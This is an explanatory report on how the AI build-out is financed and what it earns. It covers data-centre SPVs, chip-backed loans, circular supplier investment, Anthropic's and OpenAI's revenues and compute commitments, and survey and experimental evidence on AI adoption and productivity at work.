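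The owner of a large project is often a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company that exists only to own the project and borrow against it. Meta, for example, is building Hyperion, a two-gigawatt data centre in Louisiana, for about $30 billion. Meta owned the whole project until it sold 80% to Blue Owl, an investment firm, for about $2.5 billion, and the two became partners in a joint venture called Beignet. In October 2025 Beignet borrowed $27 billion, or 90% of the project's cost, by selling bonds.

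Meta will be the only tenant, and its rent will repay the bonds by 2049. The lenders wanted twenty years of dependable income, but Meta wanted to be able to leave if the technology changed. The contract gives Meta five consecutive four-year leases, starting in 2029, and lets it give up all or part of the site whenever one ends. Whatever it gives up goes up for sale, and Meta must make up the difference if the price is below a guaranteed minimum.

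Suppose, with invented figures, that Meta leaves in 2037, when Beignet still owes its bondholders $20 billion and the guaranteed minimum is also $20 billion. If the site sells for $12 billion, Meta pays the other $8 billion. The bondholders get all their money back, while Blue Owl gets nothing for its stake. If Meta were bankrupt and could not pay, the bondholders would lose the $8 billion. They therefore rely much more on Meta's survival than on the site's value, which is why the bonds have a credit rating only one notch below Meta's own.

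Beignet pays 6.58% interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that the difference will add more than $5 billion in interest over the life of the debt, which Meta will pay through higher rent. In return, Meta keeps the debt off its balance sheet. He thinks this is worth the extra interest to Meta because investors value it like a software company and would value it less highly if it looked like an owner of heavy infrastructure. His explanation holds only if investors overlook commitments that rating agencies already count.

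US accounting rules let Meta keep both the future rent and the guarantee off its balance sheet. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta is certain to owe one or the other, though the guarantee would cost nothing if the site sold for more than the minimum. However, Meta is most likely to leave when it needs less computing power, and other companies may well need less at the same time. The site would then sell for little, and the guarantee would cost Meta the most.

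### Private credit and loans secured on chips

Private credit consists of loans that investment funds negotiate directly with borrowers and usually keep until the borrower repays. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that such loans to AI companies have grown from almost nothing to over $200 billion, nearly 8% of all private credit, and could reach $300-600 billion by 2030. Their broad definition of AI companies includes cloud and "big data" companies. If a borrower defaults, the fund's investors bear the loss. Most funds lock in their investors' money for years, so losses would be less likely to start a rush of withdrawals than at a bank.

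On average these funds charge AI companies 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, and other borrowers 6.1. Aldasoro and colleagues contrast this with the high share prices of AI companies, and conclude that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating future profits. But both groups could be right, because a lender receives the same interest however well a company does, while a shareholder's gains have no upper limit. A company that might fail or grow tenfold can therefore have valuable shares and still be a risky borrower. The comparison also mixes different companies, since the average loan is only $169 million and the highest valuations belong to much larger firms.

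Lenders can also take the chips as security. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a $34.5 billion loan for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips. A special-purpose vehicle (SPV) borrows the money, buys racks of the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lenders pay in about sixteen stages as the racks arrive, so the debt stays roughly in line with the equipment that secures it. Broadcom, which profits when more TPUs go into use, has promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion. The remaining $4.5 billion has no such protection, and the SPV repays it last.

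If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could take over the lease or have the racks sold. For example, if the racks sold for $15 billion when the SPV still owed $26 billion of the protected debt and $4 billion of the unprotected debt, all the proceeds would go to the protected lenders. Broadcom would pay them the missing $11 billion, and the unprotected lenders would lose their entire $4 billion. The unprotected lenders charge 8.5% interest for taking this risk, while most protected lenders charge 5.75%.

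Selling the chips might well bring in less than the lenders hope. Finance companies have long lent against aircraft, but Van Nieuwerburgh points out that AI chips become obsolete much sooner. If Anthropic defaulted because demand for AI had collapsed, few other companies would want the chips.

Other loans rely on a customer's contract. At Lake Mariner, one of five data-centre projects for Anthropic, companies set up by the developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75%. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the buildings for ten years and supply the computing capacity to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can pay the rent and take over the lease, or make a payment towards the debt. This protection starts for each building only when its lease begins. Until then, the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish construction, which may partly explain the high interest rate.

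### Circular financing

Nvidia has said it will invest $3 billion in Meta's share sale, and AMD $1 billion, according to Globes. Both companies sell chips to Meta, so some of the money is likely to come back to them. If Meta spent all of Nvidia's $3 billion on Nvidia's products, Nvidia would report $3 billion of revenue. At its usual gross margin of about 75%, the products would cost about $750 million to make. Nvidia would end up with about $750 million less cash and $3 billion of Meta shares. In effect it would have exchanged chips for shares, but its accounts would show an ordinary sale.

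Such sales may make demand look larger than it is. The effect is small for Meta, because $3 billion is about 2% of its planned capex for 2026 and Meta would probably have bought the chips anyway. The effect is larger for a young company that could not afford chips without its supplier's money. Its orders are evidence that the supplier believes in AI, but not that anyone is paying to use it. Investors who see only the supplier's rising sales may value both companies too highly.

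Higher valuations can also increase the supplier's reported profit. Amazon recorded pre-tax gains of $9.5 billion on its investments in Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025.

The main argument for these deals is that suppliers are well placed to take the risk. They have plenty of cash and know a lot about how their customers use the products. A supplier that buys shares also takes any losses before lenders do, so the customer can grow without taking on debt it may not be able to repay.

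That protection is weakest in a general downturn. If demand for AI fell, Nvidia would sell fewer chips just as its shares in customers lost value. Broadcom might likewise have to compensate Anthropic's lenders under its guarantee while its own sales were falling. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that these ties could spread trouble from one company through the whole industry. Circular financing can therefore make a downturn worse for all customers, even though it can protect individual ones.

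### Could a lack of money limit compute?

Epoch AI argued in an August 2026 case study of Anthropic that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on the frontier labs' compute. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American data centres, although its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors have since committed almost $50 billion in loans: $34.5 billion for the chips and about $15.2 billion for the five data-centre projects. Many committed before Anthropic's revenue surged in spring 2026, so they were relying on growth that had not yet happened.

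The largest companies have had little trouble raising money since then. At the end of October Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, and investors offered to buy about $115 billion, according to Globes. Microsoft's longest bonds, which mature in 2066, pay 1.05 percentage points more than US government bonds. Investors were demanding about 1.33 points over government bonds for Alphabet's 40-year bonds. On $10 billion of borrowing, that higher rate would cost Alphabet about $28 million a year more than Microsoft would pay, which is too little to affect Alphabet's plans.

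On October 30, the rating agency S&P kept Meta's credit rating at AA- but changed its outlook from stable to negative, which means it may lower the rating later. S&P expects Meta's free cash flow to be minus $71 billion in 2027, and expects Meta to cover its entire 2028 shortfall with debt. It is also unsure when AI will bring in more than it costs. Meta disputes this assessment.

So far the evidence favours Epoch AI's view. Microsoft cut its spending plans in October because deliveries were late, not because it lacked money, and Meta raised the lower end of its planned spending range in the same month that its outlook worsened.

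Companies with less cash are more exposed. In the financial year to May 2026, Oracle spent $55.7 billion on capex but generated only $32 billion from its operations, and it planned to raise $45-50 billion from investors, according to Khaleej Times. Its shares lost 36% of their value between January and late July. If lenders became more cautious, Oracle and heavily indebted neoclouds such as CoreWeave would have to slow down long before Microsoft did. That would also affect labs such as OpenAI, which depends on data centres that Oracle is building.

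The case study is weaker evidence that labs can borrow on their own credit. Lenders without Broadcom's protection supplied only 13% of the money for Anthropic's chips. They also committed during extraordinary growth, and a lab with disappointing revenue might not have found anyone willing to lend on similar terms.

It is also unclear how far the method can expand. Broadcom and its financial partners, Apollo and Blackstone, want to finance more than 20 gigawatts of chips for Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs by 2028. At the first deal's cost per gigawatt, that would require almost $700 billion. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share as in the first deal, its guarantees would total as much as $580 billion, though it would not owe all of that at once, because each guarantee shrinks as the lab pays rent.

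Other borrowers will be looking for money at the same time. SpaceX, which builds rockets and runs some of the largest AI data centres, plans to invest $278 billion in 2027, up from $88.1 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua. If Broadcom cannot extend its guarantees that far, the labs will need other guarantors or will have to pay rates closer to the 8.5% that Anthropic's unprotected lenders charge. On $700 billion of debt, the difference between 8.5% and 5.75% is about $19 billion a year in interest, more than Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

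## How much do AI companies earn, and at what cost?

Investors have financed the boom because they expect AI companies' revenue to keep growing. Until recently, outsiders could judge that expectation mainly from leaks and figures the companies chose to release. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published a prospectus, the document a company must issue before selling shares to the public, and a week later it added its third-quarter results. OpenAI, its closest rival, has published nothing comparable.

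### Anthropic's revenue and costs

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was fourteen times as high as a year earlier, but the company still had an operating loss of $693 million after compute, salaries and resellers' fees. The table adds quarterly figures from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) and The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026).

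| | First half 2025 | First half 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16bn | $16.29bn | $11.56bn | $16.96bn |
| Compute and infrastructure | $2.33bn | $8.95bn | $5.6bn | $9.9bn |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $0.50 | $1.82 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating result | -$2.14bn | -$0.69bn | +$0.97bn | -$0.57bn |

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion, or 27% of its compute bill, on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026. Free access to Claude cost at most $640 million, and at least $5.9 billion went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. Serving paying customers took about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue, and partner fees and marketing took another 19 cents. That left 66 cents for research and everything else, compared with 2 cents a year earlier.

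Anthropic clearly charges at least as much for each answer as it costs to produce, though critics of the boom often suspect that labs charge less. But if Anthropic cut back on training, its revenue might hold up for only a few months. More than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Many customers of these newer models would have kept paying for an older Claude if nothing better existed, but OpenAI and Google would have kept releasing better models.

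### Why the net loss was $80.7 billion

Anthropic's net loss for the half-year was $80.7 billion, about five times its revenue, and $72.4 billion of that loss came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion and lets the lender swap the loan for 10 million shares, worth $100 each at the time. If the shares rise to $500, the lender has a claim worth $5 billion. The company must then show a debt of $5 billion in its accounts and report the $4 billion increase as a loss, although it has paid no money. When the lender converts the loan, the debt disappears and the other shareholders own a smaller part of a more valuable company.

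The charge is a real cost to those shareholders, but it doesn't require Anthropic to spend cash, and it grew because investors valued the company more highly. It totaled $94.3 billion in the first nine months of the year. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports a further $10.4 billion loss, mainly from the accounting for financing agreements with partners. The operating loss for the same nine months was only $1.3 billion.

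Cash flow is a better guide to whether Anthropic can pay its bills. Its operations generated $3.93 billion in cash in the first half of the year, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Capital spending was only $482 million because Anthropic rents nearly all its computing power, so free cash flow was about $3.45 billion. A company can have an operating loss and positive cash flow at the same time because some costs, such as shares given to employees, use no cash. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held about $132 billion at the end of September.

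### Slower growth and dearer compute in the third quarter

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47% in the third quarter, even though final revenue was slightly above the preliminary figure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Revenue per dollar of compute had risen from $0.40 at the start of 2025 to $2.08 before falling to $1.72, and the company went from an operating profit in the second quarter to a loss in the third.

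Anthropic blames the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations. The donation charge is larger than the $1.5 billion fall in the operating result. Without that charge, Anthropic would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

The short-term compute matters more for the future. Anthropic usually orders capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it. When demand exceeds those orders, it rents extra machines, which it says cost "significantly more" than comparable ones under long contracts, though it doesn't disclose the premium. If the premium was 50%, the same machines would have cost $3.3 billion under long contracts, and revenue per dollar of compute would have been $2.07, almost exactly the second-quarter figure. If the premium was smaller, other causes would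 have to explain part of the fall. Cheaper models and discounts are one such cause, and Nolan reports that they reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. That accounts for about 6 cents of the 36-cent drop.

The third quarter therefore looks more like the result of ordering too little compute than of weakening demand. The ratio may not recover soon, though, because Anthropic expects to rent even more short-term compute in the near future. Demand has since picked up. Anthropic reported run-rate revenue of $81 billion in its November filing (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*), compared with $68 billion when third-quarter revenue is multiplied by four. In the same filing, the company warns that growth may slow sharply.

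### Who pays Anthropic?

About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by use, according to The Indian Express (2026). Some large customers have promised to spend a minimum amount, but others can use Claude less whenever they choose. But as a group, customers who were already buying Claude in September 2025 were spending about nine times as much a year later, even though some had left.

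Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue between January and September, and none supplied more than 10%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). The top five's share fell from 36% in the first quarter to 21% in the third, although revenue from them roughly doubled, from $1.7 billion to $3.6 billion.

Anthropic depends much more heavily on its resellers than on any single customer. The cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. No customer accounts for more than 10%, so Anthropic must be counting the businesses that use Claude as its customers, not the cloud companies that bill them. The resellers also compete with Anthropic and can see its prices and commercial terms. If one of them promoted its own model instead, Anthropic could lose more revenue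 than if its largest customer left.

Anthropic also warns that many of its customers depend on venture funding, the money that investors put into young companies that are not yet profitable. If those investors lost enthusiasm for AI, these customers would have less to spend on Claude. Anthropic's revenue could then fall at the same time as it became harder for the company to raise money itself.

Anthropic estimates that 5-7% of its 2026 revenue, or roughly $2 billion by the end of September, came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. It is trying to turn this money away. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) suggests that these customers include other labs training their models on Claude's answers.

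### How much compute has Anthropic promised to buy?

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments range from about $417 billion to more than $900 billion. Most of the difference comes from different ways of counting contracts that Anthropic can cancel or that have no fixed price.

| Total | What it counts | How much is binding |
|---|---|---|
| $417bn | Commitments made since the end of 2025 | Largely payable regardless of use |
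| $441bn | The non-cancellable part of seven contracts worth $630bn (Tully) | All |
| $518bn | Spending over about a decade, from a September draft of the prospectus | About 80%, or $414bn |
| $807bn | The highest possible value of every contract named in October | A mixture |
| $900.9bn | All purchase commitments and leases in the November 10 filing, many lasting until 2045 | Excludes $150-175bn with no fixed amount |

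Reuters reported the $518 billion figure, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) gives the share that is binding. The $807 billion figure is a New York Times tally, which Muppidi and Hirsch explain in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*.

The October totals can be reconciled by listing the contracts. Anthropic will pay Broadcom $161.2 billion to lease TPUs. It will also buy computing services from SpaceXAI (up to $120.5 billion), Google ($114.5 billion), Amazon ($110 billion), Microsoft ($44.9 billion), and the neoclouds Nscale (up to $44.6 billion) and Lambda (up to $41.3 billion). These seven contracts add up to $637 billion, close to Tully's total. Without the Broadcom leases, the sum is just over $475 billion, the figure the Wall Street Journal gave for capacity agreements, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from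 Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Adding about $20 billion of AMD equipment and a planned $125-150 billion of further TPU capacity raises the seven-contract total to $782-807 billion.

The contract with SpaceXAI, part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, shows how much cancellation terms matter. At full delivery Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month until 2029. But from early 2027 it can cancel on 90 days' notice, so its firm obligation at any time will be only about $9 billion. SpaceXAI has the same right, so Anthropic could lose the machines at short notice. Most of the Lambda contract can also lapse if Lambda fails to secure a building in time. Without these two contracts, the binding total is about $480 billion, somewhat more than Tully's $441 billion.

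The November total is higher partly because it covers arrangements that the October filing did not describe individually, probably including long leases for data centres that Anthropic will equip itself. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027. When the total stood at $895.4 billion, $447.5 billion of it was due by the end of 2030. Those figures imply average payments of roughly $116 billion a year between late 2027 and 2030, three times the rate at which Anthropic was paying for compute in the third quarter of 2026.

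Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said early in 2026 that misjudging demand could bankrupt the company. If a lab buys enough compute for revenue to grow tenfold in a year and revenue grows only fivefold, the lab still has to pay for all of it. Anthropic later sold about $81 billion of shares when it went public on November 19, according to the Associated Press. Together with the $132 billion it already held, that would cover its committed bills for about two years without any revenue, assuming it had no other costs. One year of disappointing sales would no longer bankrupt the company by itself, but several might.

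### OpenAI and the missing $20 billion

OpenAI's 2025 accounts became public through a leak to the writer Ed Zitron, which the Financial Times verified. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. It spent $2.60 for every dollar it earned. Anthropic spent slightly more per dollar that year, $2.76, with costs of $12.65 billion and revenue of $4.59 billion.

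The two companies have since diverged. The Next Web reported that in the third quarter of 2026 OpenAI had about $10 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. It was still spending about $2.10 per dollar of revenue, even with some costs left out, while Anthropic spent $1.03 with all operating costs included. A likely reason is that most ChatGPT users pay nothing, whereas Anthropic sells mainly to businesses.

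OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI disputes the impression that growth has stalled and describes itself as "rapidly growing". Both descriptions could be accurate, because $50 billion is about two and a half times the level at the end of 2025, even if all the growth came before October. Two months is too short to show that growth has ended, but even a pause of a few months would be expensive for a company that planned to spend around $750 billion on compute through 2030.

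In September several outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion. Axios later reported that it was $50 billion. The figures differ because the first counted sales through partners gross, while the second counts them net.

Suppose a business pays a cloud company $100 for access to a model, and the cloud company keeps $20 and passes $80 to the lab. The lab would report $100 of revenue and a $20 cost under gross counting, or $80 of revenue under net counting. Its profit is the same, but its sales look 25% larger under gross counting. Accountants use gross counting if the lab is the seller (the "principal"), and net counting if the cloud company is the seller and pays the lab a share. In June, Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* identified the choice of method as something regulators and investors would examine closely in Anthropic's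 accounts.

The size of the adjustment suggests that OpenAI's partners keep much more than 20% of their sales. At 20%, a $20 billion adjustment would require $100 billion of partner sales, more than OpenAI's entire gross revenue. The partners must keep at least 29%, and they probably keep far more because OpenAI sells most ChatGPT subscriptions directly.

Anthropic's $81 billion run-rate counts partner sales gross, while OpenAI's $50 billion is net, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Anthropic's payments to partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, about 17% of its revenue for the period. Subtracting 17% from its run-rate leaves about $67 billion. Anthropic is therefore ahead on either method, with roughly $81 billion to OpenAI's $70 billion gross, or $67 billion to $50 billion net, though the figures come from slightly different dates.

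### How much cloud growth comes from the labs?

Cloud sales also suggest strong demand for AI. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue rose 39% from a year earlier at Amazon Web Services (AWS), 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 103% at Google Cloud. Some of that revenue came from frontier labs, which pay partly with money they raised from the same cloud companies, so the growth is weaker evidence of demand from other businesses.

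The cloud companies' headline growth rates don't separate AI labs from other customers, but Anthropic's accounts put an upper limit on its contribution. AWS had revenue of $33.0 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and Google Cloud had $15.2 billion, so the growth rates imply that together they added about $28.5 billion. Anthropic's entire compute bill rose by about $7.8 billion over the same period. If all of that increase had gone to Amazon and Google, it would account for 27% of their combined growth. Anthropic's true share is lower because it also rents from SpaceXAI and others, but purchases by other labs would add to the labs' combined share.

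Microsoft has depended heavily on OpenAI. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in 2025 costs, or up to $17 billion, went to Microsoft. Part of that was probably a share of OpenAI's revenue rather than a payment for computing. Azure's revenue was more than $75 billion in the year to June 2025 and growing fast, so OpenAI probably accounted for somewhat less than a fifth of it.

Most cloud growth at Amazon and Google therefore seems to come from customers other than Anthropic. Many of these customers also buy AI, including the labs' models. If OpenAI counts only its share of the revenue when Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, Microsoft presumably reports the full price as cloud revenue. Those sales are good evidence of demand because outside customers pay for them.

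### The compute shortage of 2026

During 2026, customers wanted more AI than the labs could supply. Demand for tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, grew faster than the number of chips available to process them, so labs limited how much their subscribers could use. Anthropic told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", which is why it paid extra for $5 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30%, which is strong evidence of scarcity because chips normally become cheaper to rent as they age and faster ones appear.

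The price of using the models still fell. Anthropic cut its Opus prices by 20% in September, and OpenAI had made a fivefold cut in July. Labs can charge less in a shortage if better software gets more work out of each chip. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model reduced the cost of a typical task by about 40%, through lower prices and greater efficiency combined, without reducing the company's margins.

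Competition, particularly from open models, which anyone can download and run, also pushed prices down. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models processed 13% of text traffic in April and more than half in August. Yet Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. Vercel's customers seem to use cheap models for large volumes of simple work and pay much more for difficult tasks. Demand for tokens can therefore grow very quickly without a matching increase in the leading labs' revenue.

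The shortage makes it hard to predict the labs' future finances from their current ones. Keeping every chip busy raises a lab's margins, while paying extra for short-term rentals lowers them. Much of the capacity Anthropic has ordered will arrive from 2027 onwards. If demand still exceeds supply then, the new machines will replace expensive short-term rentals and its margins should improve. If other labs' orders arrive at the same time and the shortage ends, Anthropic will have to pay for most of the machines whether or not it has enough work for them. It has warned investors that margins may shrink as new hardware arrives before the revenue to pay for it.

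## Who uses AI at work, and what do they gain?

The labs will have enough work for the machines they have ordered only if businesses keep finding more uses for AI. Even for current use, survey estimates range from 25% to 89% of businesses.

### Why surveys of AI use disagree

The lowest figure, for US businesses, comes from the Census Bureau's fortnightly survey. Lichtenberg (2026) reports the latest result in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of workers, and Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, discusses a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives. The highest figure comes from the consultancy McKinsey, in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). For Europe, ABC Money's *BCC says wider AI adoption could lift UK GDP more than 10%* (2026) gives the results of a British government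 survey, and Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026) gives those of a European Central Bank (ECB) survey.

| Survey | Who or what it counts | What counts as use | Latest result | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US businesses with employees | Any business function, last two weeks | 25%, autumn 2026 | 18%, December 2025 |
| Gallup | US employees | In their job, at least a few times a year | 53%, August 2026 | 45%, August 2025 |
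| Gallup | US employees | In their job, daily | 16%, August 2026 | 10%, August 2025 |
| Atlanta Fed | US workers, by employer | An executive reports that the firm uses AI | 78%, November 2025 | asked only once |
| UK government | UK businesses | At least one AI technology | 32%, 2026 | 16%, 2025 |
| ECB | Workers in 11 euro-area countries | On the job | 52%, 2026 | 26%, 2024 |
| McKinsey | People who answered its survey | Their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | 89%, mid-2026 | 88%, mid-2025 |

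The Census Bureau counts each business once, regardless of size, and large businesses are more likely to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averages six surveys up to early October and finds that 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21-24% of those with fewer than 50. The large businesses are 0.9% of the total but employ 56% of workers, by Allen's count. If the large businesses that use AI are of average size for their group, they employ 23% of all workers (40.7% of 56%). The same calculation for smaller businesses adds about 11%, so on these figures the 23% of businesses that use AI employ 34% of workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of the Census data from a year ago, found a similar gap, with the 18% of firms that used AI employing 32% of workers.

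Gallup's 53% is higher still, partly because it includes people who use AI only a few times a year. The 32% who use it at least a few times a week are a better match for the Census question. Some employees also use chatbots without their employer's knowledge, and the person who fills in the Census form may not know whether colleagues use AI.

Changes in the survey question make the growth in AI use look steeper than it is. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) shows that measured use rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, then jumped to about 18% when the Bureau broadened the question. The Week describes the current 25% as up from 13% a year earlier, but the two figures appear to come from different questions. Under the broader question alone, use has risen by about seven percentage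 points since December 2025. The Bureau changed the wording again on October 19, 2026, when an executive order required it to ask about "Super Intelligence" instead, so the next few results may also be hard to compare.

McKinsey's figure does not represent companies in general well, because more than a third of its respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. Selection can also skew figures for small firms. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on alumni of a Goldman Sachs training programme, who use AI almost four times as often as small businesses in the Census data. People who sign up for business training are probably keener than most to try new tools.

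### Light users and heavy spenders

Most people who use AI at work use it lightly. In the Atlanta Fed's survey, 35% of respondents used it for up to an hour a week and 29% for one to five hours. Gallup found that daily use is common mainly in technology (44% of employees), finance (29%) and professional services (24%). Likewise, about 70% of euro-area firms used AI in 2025, but only 7% described their use as significant, according to Cyprus Mail's *Euro area firms embrace AI but deep adoption still limited* (2026).

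Even frequent use of AI can cost very little. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* reports that among the Goldman alumni who use AI, 63% do so every day, yet 73% pay nothing or less than $100 a month. Software developers' AI use costs far more because their coding agents use so much compute. Suppose, using invented prices, that a company has 90 office workers with $20 monthly subscriptions and 10 developers who each use $1,000 of AI a month. The developers would account for 85% of the $11,800 monthly bill, and doubling the office workers' spending would raise it by only 15%.

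Software developers are Anthropic's largest market, according to The Week. In McKinsey's survey, one respondent in five said their organisation had limited its use of AI because of running costs. Respondents who reported the largest profits from AI were about three times as likely as others to have limited coding agents in particular. The labs' revenue could therefore keep growing quickly with little change in the number of users, but it depends heavily on software developers.

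### What companies report

Companies report small gains from AI. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm in the past three years. In *High hopes*, Klement puts the average productivity gain at about 0.3%.

The same executives expect a gain of 1.4% over the next three years. Such forecasts deserve some scepticism. In 2025, 32% of respondents to McKinsey's survey expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but only 14% of respondents the following year said it had.

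The Bank of England's estimate of a 0.5% gain over three years also comes from companies. Heaton (2026), in *Half a per cent in three years*, traces it to the Bank's Monetary Policy Report of November 2026, which draws on a regular survey of British firms. The original wording refers to the firms surveyed, some of which don't use AI, although The Week presents the figure as the gain among companies that adopted it. About 71% of British firms in the executive survey used AI in January 2026. If the rest gained nothing, the average gain among users would be about 0.7%. A gain of 0.5% across the whole American economy would be worth about $155 billion a year, somewhat more than the combined run-rates of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies, however, also sell outside America and to consumers.

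In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents said that AI had added to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as in 2025. That share doesn't measure how much each organisation gained, so it could stay flat while profits from AI grew. But there is little sign that large gains have spread, because the share who attribute at least 5% of operating profit to AI and call its effect significant also stayed at about 6%, even though more organisations were using AI widely.

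Studies that compare firms give mixed results. The ECB researchers found no significant difference in productivity between users and non-users overall, but users in technology sectors reported higher productivity. A Bank for International Settlements study of more than 12,000 European and American firms, summarised in Cebr (2026), found that adopting AI raised revenue per employee by about 4%. Most of that gain came from capital deepening, which means that each worker had more equipment and software. The firms had to pay for that capital, so their profits may not have risen by nearly as much.

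### What the productivity statistics can detect

Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is close to the average since 1947 and above the roughly 1.5% a year of the 2010s, but it is unclear how much of the improvement is due to AI. The Bank of England puts AI's contribution in Britain at 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year since early 2024. An effect of that size in the United States would be smaller than the usual year-to-year variation.

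National productivity figures also combine the companies that make technology with those that use it. In *Is UK productivity growth low?*, Piton and Cadamagnani (2026) attribute the recent acceleration in American productivity to technology. If a cloud company sells far more computing with the same staff, national productivity rises even if its customers gain nothing. The boom can last only if those customers gain too, because otherwise they will eventually stop paying.

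Workers report much larger gains than companies do. In the ECB's survey, the median user reported saving three hours a week, about 8% of a 37-hour week. If the 52% of workers who use AI all saved that much and spent the time producing more, output would be about 4% higher, roughly ten times the gain executives report. Either workers overestimate the time they save, or much of it doesn't turn into extra output.

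### Experiments on coding and office work

Controlled experiments suggest both explanations are partly right. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), the nonprofit METR recruited 16 developers working on large software projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards the developers still believed AI had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust workers' own estimates.

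The slowdown finding is out of date. In METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, developers from the first experiment took about 18% less time on tasks with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because many developers refused to submit tasks that they might have to do without AI.

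A larger study, *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2024) by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, found gains even with early tools. It combined three experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Randomly chosen developers received an assistant that suggested code as they typed. Those who used it completed about 26% more tasks, though the estimate is imprecise. Less experienced developers gained most, which may help explain why METR's experts did worse. None of these experiments covers the much stronger agents available at the end of 2026.

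*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative experiment on office work. The six-month experiment covered 7,137 workers at 66 firms and gave a random selection of them an AI assistant built into their email, documents and meetings. In the second half of the experiment, those who used the assistant spent two hours less on email each week and worked less outside normal hours. The researchers found no change in the number or type of tasks people did. Employees seem to have kept much of the time saved as free time, which is good for them but does not add to their employer's revenue.

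### Are the gains late, or just narrow?

This evidence may mean that the large gains will come once companies have reorganised. Electricity is the usual precedent. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David describes how factory owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. They gained little from this. Later they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work. American factory productivity surged in the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations opened.

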